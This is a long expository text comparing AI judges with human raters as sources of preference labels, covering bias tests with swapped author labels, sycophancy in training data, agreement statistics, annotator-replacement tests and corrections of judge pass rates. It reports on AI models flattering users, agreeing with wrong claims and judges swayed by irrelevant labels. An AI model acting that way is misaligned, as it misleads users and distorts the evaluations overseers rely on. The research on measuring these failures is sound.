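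Human raters can also share tastes. According to *The Bias Lives in the Weights*, about 40 contractors provided the preference labels for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and three out of four were under 35. A developer can bring in other tastes by recruiting more varied raters, but with AI labels they need a different judge or a mixed panel.

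## Testing for bias by social group, authority and stated opinion

Raters can also respond to who wrote an answer, or to what the user hopes to hear. In a counterfactual test for this, the developer keeps the two answers fixed, changes one fact about the writer or the user, and sees whether the verdict changes. Swapping "man" and "woman" on the two train answers was one such test.

### Changing the label but not the text

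In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran counterfactual tests on six AI judges. Each judge compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative texts, mostly stories. The prompt included an invented label for each text, such as its date or its author's age. The team then swapped the labels and repeated the comparisons.

The table shows results for four of the judges on the creative texts. Each row compares two labels, and each figure is the percentage of times a judge chose the first text when it had the row's first label, minus the percentage when it had the second label.

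| Labels | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educated / uneducated author | +8 | +19 | +65 | +46 |
| Written in 2025 / in 1950 | +16 | +9 | +71 | +14 |
| Human / AI author | +16 | +7 | +25 | +11 |
| Old / young author | +8 | +7 | +29 | +15 |
| Male / female author | −2 | +1 | −6 | −2 |
| Black / White author | 0 | +3 | +4 | +8 |

Education and date had large effects on some judges, while gender and ethnicity had small ones. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges are effectively insensitive to gender labels. That is a little too strong, because these are net figures, and a judge could favour men on some stories and women on others with little overall effect. With only 100 pairs, it's also hard to distinguish a shift of a few points from chance.

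A label can also be relevant. On the factual questions, GPT-4o favoured an expert over an unknown source by 18 points, and an ordinary human over an unknown source by 7. Experts are more often right, so a judge that can't check an answer has some reason to trust them. Similarly, a scientific explanation from 1950 may be out of date. Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point preference for recent stories is harder to justify.

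The judges' explanations rarely revealed these effects. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the dates when it explained its choices between stories, but Qwen3-235B mentioned ethnicity in 46 percent of its explanations on factual questions, where its net shift was only 3 points. Developers would therefore detect bias more reliably by swapping the labels than by reading the explanations.

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, tested 20 models on choices between two people instead of two texts. When choosing who should get something desirable, such as a promotion or a loan, most models chose women slightly more often than men. Removing the gender field reduced this gap but didn't close it, probably because the candidates' names still indicated their gender. The effect of ethnicity was extremely small, and it disappeared when Rozado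 removed the ethnicity field. The order of the candidates had a marked effect, so a test for social bias should also present each pair in both orders.

### The same essays from different students

A model can treat groups differently in its comments without changing its verdict. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B for feedback on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. They submitted each essay several times, changing only a sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American."

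For each description, the team listed the 20 words that most distinguished its feedback from feedback on the same essays with a contrasting description, or with none. They then measured what share of the feedback these words made up, leaving out common words and words about the essay topic:

| Description of the student | Share with no description | Change with the description (points) |
|---|---|---|
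| Unmotivated | 5.8% | +4.3 |
| English language learner | 4.9% | +3.8 |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | +3.3 |
| Does not meet academic standards | 10.6% | +2.4 |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | +2.0 |
| Black | 1.0% | +1.9 |
| Asian | 2.4% | +1.4 |
| Female | 6.1% | +0.6 |

Feedback for Black students used "great", "excellent" and "powerful" more often than feedback for White students, and "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" less often. Feedback for girls used "love" and "wonderful" more often. Feedback for English language learners focused more on spelling and verbs and less on argument and reasoning.

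Tan and colleagues conclude that students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled received more praise and less constructive criticism. They base this on the word lists and reading examples, rather than a count of comments that praised or criticised. The percentages also need careful reading, because the team measured the words in the same feedback they had used to choose them, which made an increase almost certain. The 180 percent rise for Black students also starts from a base of only 1 percent.

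Some of the adaptation may be appropriate. The prompt asked for feedback that would best address the student's needs, and a student who is learning English may need more help with verbs. This doesn't justify adapting feedback to race, because a student's race doesn't indicate what their essay needs. When the team gave only a name associated with a group, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

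In *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing* (Sparks, 2026), a news article on the research, Phalen argues that teachers have a discernment that language models lack. The experiment can't support this, because no teachers commented on the essays. Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which teachers, especially White teachers, overpraised minority students and withheld criticism from them. The models may have learned this pattern from people. Sparks notes that the study didn't include the newest models. The study tested written comments, so it doesn't show that the same models would give biased preference labels.

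### People and AI judges with the same labels

To find out whether people do better, researchers have to give both kinds of rater the same texts and labels. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early comparison, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024), showed that misinformation and signs of authority can sway both people and AI judges. Two later experiments measured how much authorship labels sway each kind of rater and got opposite results.

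Nahar and colleagues had 505 people and three AI judges rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each participant saw 32 comments, either with no information about the author or with the same label on all of them, such as "written by human" or "written by AI".

| Rater | Sound comments | Comments with a fallacy | Gap |
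|---|---|---|---|
| People, no label | 3.84 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| People, "written by human" | 3.84 | 3.35 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |

The 3.84 is an average over all the human groups, because the labels barely affected their ratings of sound comments. But when people believed a person had written a fallacious comment, they rated it almost a point higher, which removed about two thirds of the gap between their ratings of sound and fallacious comments. The label "human with AI assistance" had a similar effect. The AI judges' ratings did not differ reliably between labels.

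The AI judges were clearly less biased by author labels than the human raters, but they were not better at judging logic. Without labels, the gap between ratings of sound and fallacious comments was larger for people than for any of the three models. People and models may use the scale differently, so these gaps aren't perfectly comparable. Still, hiding the author from the human raters would remove most of the reason to replace them with AI.

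Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found much more label bias in AI models than in people. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of the two passages better matched the intended style. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels reversed.

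| Chose the AI passage | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Effect of reversing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

A rater who ignored the labels would choose the AI passage equally often in all three conditions. Both the human raters and the models favoured passages they believed a person had written, the models far more strongly. The models' preference persisted when Haverals and Martin used the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it.

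The difference between the experiments may come from the task. Literary style is more a matter of taste than logic is, so a label can influence the verdict more. Marioriyad's results are consistent with this, since GPT-4o favoured human authors by 16 points on stories and only 6 on factual answers. The format may also have contributed, because the Queneau experiment showed both labels side by side, while each comment in the logic experiment had only one. Rozado describes an earlier study in which models favoured women's résumés when comparing two candidates but were close to even-handed when rating each résumé separately.

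Hiding the label, as with company names, works for both AI and human raters, but not when a writer's dialect reveals their group. Testing for dialect bias requires two versions of the same text. This is less controlled than swapping a label because translating the text into another dialect may change more than the dialect.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, compared paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. Reward models were on average 4 percent less accurate at matching human preferences on the African American Language texts, and often scored these texts below their counterparts. The bias could come from unrepresentative raters or from the language model on which the reward model is built, so the result doesn't show whether AI labels would reduce or increase it.

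### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user when the facts don't justify it. To test a judge for it, a developer could add "I make it 2 hours 45 minutes" to the user's question about the train. If the judge then switches to this wrong answer, it is rewarding agreement with the user.

The best-known evidence about human raters comes from existing preference labels rather than a controlled swap. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) described each pair of answers in one of Anthropic's datasets by 23 features, such as whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. They used a regression to estimate how each feature affected raters' choices. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 percent of choices in new data, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Other features being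 equal, raters favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues also found that people and preference models often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer.

But users are often right, and then a good answer should agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore also recorded whether the user's claim was valid. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user in three sets of human preferences. The table gives the share of pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

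| Dataset | Raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59 percent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 percent in the third. Crowdworkers rewarded agreement more when the user was right about a fact than when the user was wrong about a moral question. Chatbot Arena's users did the opposite, which is more worrying. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 pairs, so the figures for each category are less certain than the overall ones.

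People may also blame human labels too much for sycophantic models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models, using three benchmarks. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In every comparison, the model had reached at least 92 percent of its later score before preference training began. All three models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and different preference labels could have a larger effect.

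An AI judge's instructions can lead it to favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 desirable-sounding values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Small models trained on the judge's scores from these rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test cases on average, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained on rubrics that favoured the opposite values.

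The team had searched for values likely to cause this problem, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. The experiment shows how a rubric can introduce sycophancy but doesn't measure how often this happens. None of these studies gave people and a recent AI judge the same pairs with only the user's opinion changed, so they don't show which is more easily swayed by it.

### Whose values a label carries

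The three datasets also differ in whose preferences they record. Community Alignment, which was built to study diverse values, showed almost no overall preference for agreeable answers. The variety of its annotators may not be the cause, because its questions and instructions also differed from those of the other datasets. A developer who collects human labels can check whether the choice of raters affects the results by recording who each rater is and comparing the groups.

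Suppose 70 percent of people prefer a blunt answer and 30 percent, mostly from one community, prefer a tactful one. If the developer asks ten randomly chosen people about each pair, about three in ten labels will be for the tactful answer, and the records will show who gave them. An AI judge that has learned the majority view will choose the blunt answer every time. A well-calibrated judge could give a soft label of [0.7, 0.3], which records the size of the minority but not who belongs to it.

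A developer can lose the advantage of a human pool by fitting one reward model to all the labels, because the model gives each answer a single score and training still follows the majority's preference. Widening the pool helps only if the minority's labels change what the developer does, for example by leading them to train separate reward models or report results for each group.

A developer could instead tell an AI judge to answer as a member of a particular group. Its answers might reflect what the model associates with the group instead of what its members think. In the feedback on the 600 essays, a single sentence about a student's ethnicity was enough to produce stereotypes. The developer would need labels from real members to check those answers.

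### Whether judges follow written principles

Supporters of AI feedback can reply that people can inspect its standard. Anyone can read the 16 principles of Anthropic's first constitution and object to one of them, which isn't possible with the tastes of a few dozen contractors. The social harmony rubric supports this reply, because a reviewer could spot the words about factual errors and delete them before training. But human raters also receive written instructions, so the important question is how closely each kind of rater follows them.

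AI judges respond to their principles. In the rubric experiment, all 20 values shifted the trained model in the expected direction, though by an average of only 3 points. But judges may find it easier to follow a principle about what to reward than one about what to ignore. Marioriyad's judges were instructed to consider correctness and clarity, but the labels still swayed them. Earlier, GPT-4 remained sensitive to order even when prompted not to be.

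*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) tested an instruction of this second kind on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7. Each judge saw two database entries and another system's decision about whether they described the same thing, then scored that decision from 0 to 10. One prompt led the judge through eight steps and told it to rely only on the evidence in the entries.

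When the researchers reversed the displayed decision but kept the evidence the same, scores changed by more than 2 points in 53 to 99 percent of pairs, depending on the setup. This isn't necessarily bias because, as Ravideshik and Kejriwal point out, a judge should lower its score when a correct decision becomes a wrong one.

Their more telling measure is the probability that a judge scores a correct decision above an incorrect one. A judge that guessed would get 0.5. With the decision visible, the probability ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, so in some setups the judges usually gave the wrong decisions higher scores. Hiding the decision worked much better than telling the judge to disregard it. When the researchers hid it and asked the same models whether the entries matched, the models reached 0.93 or more on two of the three datasets.

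## Comparing AI judges and people on the same items

Hiding a misleading decision made those judges more accurate, but a developer choosing between AI and human labels also needs to know how people would have done on the same items. Most comparisons measure how well AI judges agree with people, which can't show that the judges are less biased than people.

On the train question, seven out of ten raters preferred the wrong answer. A judge that always makes the same mistake will agree with a randomly chosen rater 70 percent of the time. Two randomly chosen raters will agree with each other 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and a judge that always gets the arithmetic right will agree with a rater only 30 percent of the time. The mistaken judge agrees with people more often than they agree with each other because it always picks the answer that most of them prefer.

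### From MT-Bench to the judges of 2026

The best-known comparison is Zheng and colleagues' 2023 MT-Bench study. With ties excluded, GPT-4 gave the same verdict as a human expert on 85 percent of pairs, while two experts gave the same verdict on 81 percent. This is good evidence that GPT-4 could predict an expert's vote, but it doesn't make GPT-4 the better rater, for the reason just given.

High agreement on individual answers can also hide large differences between the scores that judges and people give a model. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, chose a task on which people rarely disagree. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and 13 judges, two of them simple text-matching rules, marked the answers right or wrong. On a sample of 1,200 answers, individual people matched the majority verdict of three people 98.5 percent of the time.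 The best judges' scores still differed from the human scores by up to 5 points, and some judges with more than 90 percent agreement were off by more than 10 points.

For example, suppose people mark 70 of 100 answers as correct. A judge that accepts eight of the wrong answers and makes no other mistakes agrees with them 92 percent of the time and gives a score of 78. A judge that accepts four wrong answers and rejects four right ones also agrees 92 percent of the time, but gives a score of 70. On any one set of answers, a score can't be off by more than the share of answers on which the judge and people disagree. The 90 percent agreement figure is therefore presumably an average over several models, with lower agreement on those where the score was off by more than 10 points.

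Judges that give inaccurate scores can still rank models well if they are about equally lenient with every model. One of the text-matching rules accepted any answer that contained a reference answer. Its chance-corrected agreement with people was 0.64, compared with more than 0.8 for the best judges, but its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking.

Newer judges also agree more on rankings than on scores. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots break nine rules against unhealthy social behaviour, such as flattering users or claiming to have feelings. Three AI judges ranked the chatbots in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.96. But when judging Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 found violations in 28.5 percent of checks, while GPT-5.4 found them in 41.2 percent of the same checks.

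To compare the judges with people, the team had two annotators check each of 180 replies, 20 for each rule. The table shows how often two people agreed on whether a reply broke the rule, and how often each judge agreed with a person, in percent:

| Behaviour the rule forbids | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine rules together | 86.7 | 82.2 | 79.4 | 71.7 |
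| Inventing a personal life | 95.0 | 97.5 | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| Claiming emotions | 85.0 | 92.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Deferring to the user | 80.0 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Flattery | 90.0 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Prolonging the conversation | 95.0 | 82.5 | 77.5 | 57.5 |

The AI judges did well on rules with an obvious sign, such as a chatbot mentioning its childhood. They did much worse on flattery, where a rater has to decide whether the praise is out of proportion. With only 20 replies per rule, the human figure for flattery has a margin of error of about 13 points, but all three judges scored below the lower end of that range. Claude had an advantage over the other two because the team had revised the wording of the rules until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading.

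On flattery, the AI judges agreed with each other far more than with the human annotators. Over the full set of replies, kappa ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 between pairs of judges, but never exceeded 0.44 between a judge and the annotators. As in the Court study, adding a second AI judge would not have revealed the problem.

### What people and judges reward

Agreement rates don't explain why people and judges disagree. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, looked for the reasons in about 5,200 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, where users had already picked a winner. They collected verdicts on the same pairs from 32 language models and described each pair by 29 properties, such as politeness, length and freedom from severe errors. For each property i, the value φ_i is +1 if answer A does better on it, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. A Bayesian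 logistic regression then estimated the weight α_i that a rater gives to each property:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid( Σ α_i · φ_i )

The Bayesian regression starts by assuming that each weight is probably close to zero, and moves its estimates away from zero only as far as the data justify. If two answers differ on only one property, the rater prefers the one that does better on it with probability sigmoid(α_i). A probability of 50 percent means that the property doesn't affect the rater's choice.

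By this measure, the probability of preferring the answer with fewer severe errors was 62.9 percent for people and 76.2 percent for GPT-4-Turbo, a model from late 2023. For moderate errors, the figures were 52.5 and 58.0 percent. Minor errors did not seem to affect the preferences of either.

This comparison favours GPT-4-Turbo, because GPT-4-Turbo also labelled the errors. If it misses an error when labelling, it will probably miss it when judging too, so the error doesn't count against its verdicts. But if a user notices the error and votes accordingly, the error labels in the regression can't explain that vote. Four of the paper's authors checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 85.1 percent of the detected errors, but they were reviewing GPT-4-Turbo's labels rather than looking for errors independently.

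Random mistakes in people's votes could account for much of the rest of the gap. If a rater cared about severe errors as much as GPT-4-Turbo but recorded the opposite verdict one time in five, as the small retest described earlier suggests people do, the rater's figure would be about 66 percent instead of 76.2 percent (0.8 × 0.762 + 0.2 × 0.238). That is close to the human figure, so the result doesn't establish that people care much less about severe errors than GPT-4-Turbo does.

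The order in which raters rank the properties is better evidence, because random errors shrink all the weights but don't favour one property over another. When users had expressed an opinion, they most rewarded answers that supported it, while GPT-4-Turbo most rewarded freedom from severe errors. When the user's message contained a mistake or a bias, GPT-4-Turbo most rewarded correcting it, but people didn't rank this among their top three properties. People also clearly disliked answers that admitted the model's limits. Some of these answers may have been needless refusals, but training on such votes would also discourage a model from admitting that it doesn't know.

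People may also miss errors because an answer sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers with different degrees of assertiveness and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. The crowd workers found fewer factual errors in the assertive answers, at least partly because they missed more of the errors in those answers, judging by the researchers' own checks.

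### Tests with verifiable answers

To test whether an AI judge spots errors that people miss, researchers need items whose correct answer doesn't depend on opinion. JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with a wrong one for difficult questions on topics such as mathematics and coding. When the benchmark came out in 2024, GPT-4o was only slightly better than guessing at picking the correct answer.

The best judges have improved a lot since then. Norman and colleagues measured kappas for AI judges in spring 2026. Assuming half of the verdicts would be right by chance, those kappas mean that Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly on about 92 percent of pairs and Qwen 3 8B on about 64 percent. A developer therefore can't justify using a small, cheap judge by citing a frontier model's results.

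Most items in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) have one good answer and three worse ones, so random guessing is correct on them only 25 percent of the time. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

A high score on such a benchmark doesn't show that the AI judge is better than people, because people may score high too. In the fallacy experiment described earlier, for example, people who saw no author labels did better than three recent AI judges. These benchmarks also leave out questions of taste.

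### The alternative annotator test

When there is no answer key, a developer can at least check whether replacing a person with the judge would make the labels worse. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test for this, which works as follows:

1. At least three people and the judge label the same items, ideally between 50 and 100 of them, chosen at random.
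2. The developer sets one person aside. For each item, they calculate how well the judge's label agrees with the remaining people's labels, and how well the excluded person's label does.
3. They record the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the excluded person (ρ_judge), and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge (ρ_person). Ties count towards both.
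4. They test whether ρ_judge is significantly greater than ρ_person − ε. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper and easier AI labels are. If the result is significant, the judge "wins" against this person.
5. They repeat the procedure for each person, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge agrees better with the others on 15 of 100 items, the excluded person does so on 20, and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, ρ_judge is 0.80 and ρ_person is 0.85. With an ε of 0.2, the judge passes if there is strong enough evidence that it is less than 20 points behind, and a 5-point gap on 100 items meets that requirement (p is below 0.01). With an ε of 0.1, p is about 0.2 and the judge fails. The judge agreed with the others slightly less often than the person did in both cases. Passing therefore means that the judge is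 good enough given its price, and a developer should not report it as proof that the judge is better than people.

The result depends largely on ε. When Calderon and colleagues tried different values on ten datasets, nearly every judge passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly every judge failed when it was below 0.05. They recommend 0.1 when the people are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators and 0.2 when they are experts, since replacing an expert saves the most money. But this lets a judge fall furthest behind experts, whose labels are probably the most valuable. In medicine, for example, a developer could reasonably choose a smaller ε because mistakes are more serious, and the paper lists the seriousness of mistakes among the reasons for choosing a different value.

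The test can't detect a bias that the judge shares with most of the human raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that, when the labels are categories such as "first answer better", the ideal judge under their test always predicts the majority vote. So on the train question, the mistaken judge would get a perfect score, and the judge that got the arithmetic right would usually lose to a human rater.

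None of the six models in the paper passed on MT-Bench data, even with an allowance of 0.2. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68 percent of the comparisons but didn't win against any of the three experts. This may not contradict the 2023 result, because the test counted ties as a third possible verdict, and two experts then agreed only 66 percent of the time. The test also requires statistical evidence for each expert separately, which is harder to get than a similar average. The paper reports that GPT-4o failed whatever the number of items, so the small sample probably isn't the whole explanation.

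### Six judges and five law graders

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to a task where people are known to disagree. It cites an earlier study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 German law exams. On average, the highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.5 points apart on an 18-point scale.

The team selected 45 solutions to legal cases for its own test: 15 written by people alone, 15 by people with AI help, and 15 by language models. Three of five graders marked each solution without knowing where it came from. Their marks for the same solution differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100. The main AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini, was typically 10.8 points away from the average human mark and showed almost no overall tendency to be strict or lenient.

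With an ε of 0.15, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each won against three of the five graders on solutions written by people, so both passed with a winning rate of 0.60. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each won against two and failed, as did two open models that won against at most one. Each grader accounts for 0.20 of the winning rate, so a single grader can decide whether a model passes.

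The team describes the two passes as a promising direction rather than an established result. Each grader had marked only 7 to 21 of the solutions, below the recommended 50 to 100, and the 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate ran from 0.15 to 0.95.

The results were worse for solutions written by language models, the kind the benchmark is meant to grade. The correlation between GPT-5.4-mini's marks and the human average was 0.76 for people's solutions and 0.64 for the models'. In a second version of the test, the team compared the judge and the graders with the person who wrote the case. GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate was 0.60 for people's solutions and zero for the models'.

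The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because 15 solutions with three marks each give an average of only nine marks per grader, and even a good judge would struggle to reach statistical significance with so few. But the lower correlation supports the same conclusion, so a developer who wants labels for AI answers should run the test on AI answers.

Nagl and colleagues used an ε of 0.20 for this second version. A larger ε lets the judge fall further behind, so this higher value is more lenient, although they call it "stricter".

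### When each person labels only a few items

Preference datasets often have hundreds of raters who each label a handful of pairs, far too few to test each person separately as the original test does. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had 288 annotators who rated ten pairs each, so it dropped the winning rate and reported the average ρ_judge. This figure is easy to misread because ties count in the judge's favour. In the invented example, ρ_judge was 0.80 even though the excluded person did better. On an easy task where everyone usually agrees, it will be close to 1 for almost any competent rater.

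*AltRA-Test* (Calderon, Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a version that ignores who gave each label. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's, and uses Krippendorff's alpha to compare agreement within the original and altered sets. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if, with enough statistical confidence, the sets that include its labels show at most 10 percent more disagreement. For example, if alpha is 0.60 among people, their disagreement is 0.40. Disagreement may then rise to 0.44, which means alpha may fall to 0.56.

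The team tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35 percent. Counting each judge's best result from up to five prompting methods on each dataset raises the figure to 47 percent, but this is generous because several attempts give a judge more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one of the methods, and GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17.

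One dataset had known correct labels, so it could be used to check the test itself. People identified the object in a small photograph correctly 94 percent of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is reassuring, but people rarely share a strong bias about whether a picture shows a cat or a lorry. They may share a taste for confident answers when giving preferences, so passing the test on preference data is weaker evidence of accuracy.

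In most of the preference datasets, where people chose between AI outputs, alpha among the people was below 0.2. The test's allowance grows as people disagree more, and in simulations, a judge that labelled at random began to pass once alpha among people fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, because below that a pass may only mean that one unreliable source of labels can replace another.

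MultiPref, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, is above this threshold, with an alpha of 0.28. Alpha rose to 0.33 when a label from Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced one of the three human labels, and fell to 0.24 when the replacement came from GPT-5.6 Terra. On these pairs, Gemini was closer to the raters' shared preferences than another rater would have been, which is encouraging for RLAIF. But in further simulations with two groups of people with different views, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed the test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did. A developer who wants to protect a minority should run the test separately within each group, which requires at least three labels per item from that group.

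### Experts, crowd workers and AI judges

Across these studies, the task predicts an AI judge's success better than the human raters' expertise does. In the *AltRA-Test* study, every text judge, including small open models, could replace a crowd worker in deciding how a restaurant reviewer felt about the food or service, but none could replace a person in labelling persuasiveness. Human agreement (alpha) on persuasiveness was 0.31, and replacing one of the three human labels with Gemini 3.1 Pro's reduced it to 0.06.

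An AI judge can also do well on one question about an item and fail on another. In Calderon and colleagues' data, models from 2024 could replace trained annotators in describing the colours of a skin lesion but struggled with its asymmetry and irregular border. When experts rated the support chatbots gave to queer teenagers, all six models passed at judging whether an answer was sensitive, but none passed on four of the other nine aspects. The failures tended to involve emotional understanding or the teenager's circumstances.

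A 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* found a similar pattern when it compared AI judges with clinicians on 524 question-and-answer pairs from Rwanda, using 11 criteria. The best judge matched the clinicians on only four of the criteria. The judges also gave near-perfect scores on demographic bias where clinicians saw possible bias.

Experts are therefore most useful where a label depends on specialist or local knowledge, but one expert's judgment is a weak standard to measure against. The law graders often disagreed widely, but the average of their marks was much more reliable, at 0.84, where 1 is perfect. A developer who can afford only 150 expert opinions may learn more by getting three on each of 50 items than one on each of 150.

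Crowd workers and ordinary users are better than AI judges for labeling how an answer comes across to people, such as whether it seems flattering. They are less reliable on factual accuracy, at least when they have little time to check and the answer sounds confident. A strong AI judge is better for factual questions that it can reliably answer itself, and for applying explicit rules to more answers than people could read.

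These comparisons assume that the human labels come from humans. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the crowd workers in their experiment used a language model on a text summarisation task. The estimate may not carry over to preference labels, because choosing between two answers takes only a click and workers have less reason to use AI. But a worker who has to compare two long answers on an unfamiliar subject can easily paste them into a chatbot.

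If some workers copy their labels from an AI model, an AI judge will seem to agree with people more than it does. Suppose a judge agrees with people 70 percent of the time, but 30 percent of the "human" labels are copied from the same model the judge uses. The measured agreement will be 79 percent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1), and the developer will have paid human rates for AI labels. The developer can detect copying by including some pairs that popular models are known to get wrong and looking for workers who repeatedly make the same mistakes as one of those models.

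## Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

Developers don't have to choose between cheap AI labels and expensive human ones. They can have an AI judge label everything, ask people to label a small part of the same data, and use the differences to correct the judge's results. For 10,000 answers, the procedure could look like this:

1. The AI judge marks every answer as good or bad.
2. The developer draws 200 answers at random. These are the audit sample, and people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts.
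3. The developer counts how often the judge passed the answers that people called good, and how often it passed those they called bad.
4. The developer uses these two rates to correct the judge's overall pass rate.
5. The developer reports the corrected figure with a margin of error.

The sample that people check has to be random. If they check only the answers that look doubtful, they will overestimate the judge's error rate on the whole set.

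### The basic correction

Suppose the judge passes 90 percent of good answers and 20 percent of bad ones, and 62 percent of all answers pass. The share of good answers is then

(overall pass rate − pass rate of bad answers) / (pass rate of good answers − pass rate of bad answers)
= (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.60

We can check this with 6,000 good answers and 4,000 bad ones. The judge passes 5,400 of the good answers and 800 of the bad ones, which is 6,200 of the 10,000, or 62 percent.

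Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. The formula also works for win rates if "people prefer answer A" replaces "good".

The raw pass rate can also be too low. If 90 percent of the answers were good, the same judge would pass only 83 percent. Raw pass rates therefore understate the differences between models, in this case showing a 30-point difference as 21 points.

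The denominator, 0.70 here, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often. No formula can correct the results of a judge whose J is 0, even if it often agrees with people. For example, if 95 of 100 answers are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with people 95 percent of the time, but its J is 0. For this reason, Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges recommends chance-corrected agreement with experts, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026).

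The margin of error has to include the uncertainty in the two error rates. Call the overall pass rate p, the pass rates for good and bad answers t and f, and the corrected share θ. With n answers labelled by the judge, and m_good and m_bad answers of each kind in the audit sample, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + θ² · t(1 − t)/m_good + (1 − θ)² · f(1 − f)/m_bad ] / (t − f)²

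In the example, with 120 good and 80 bad answers in the audit sample, this gives a margin of 6.9 percentage points either way. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the audit sample, so having the judge label another 10,000 answers would barely narrow the margin.

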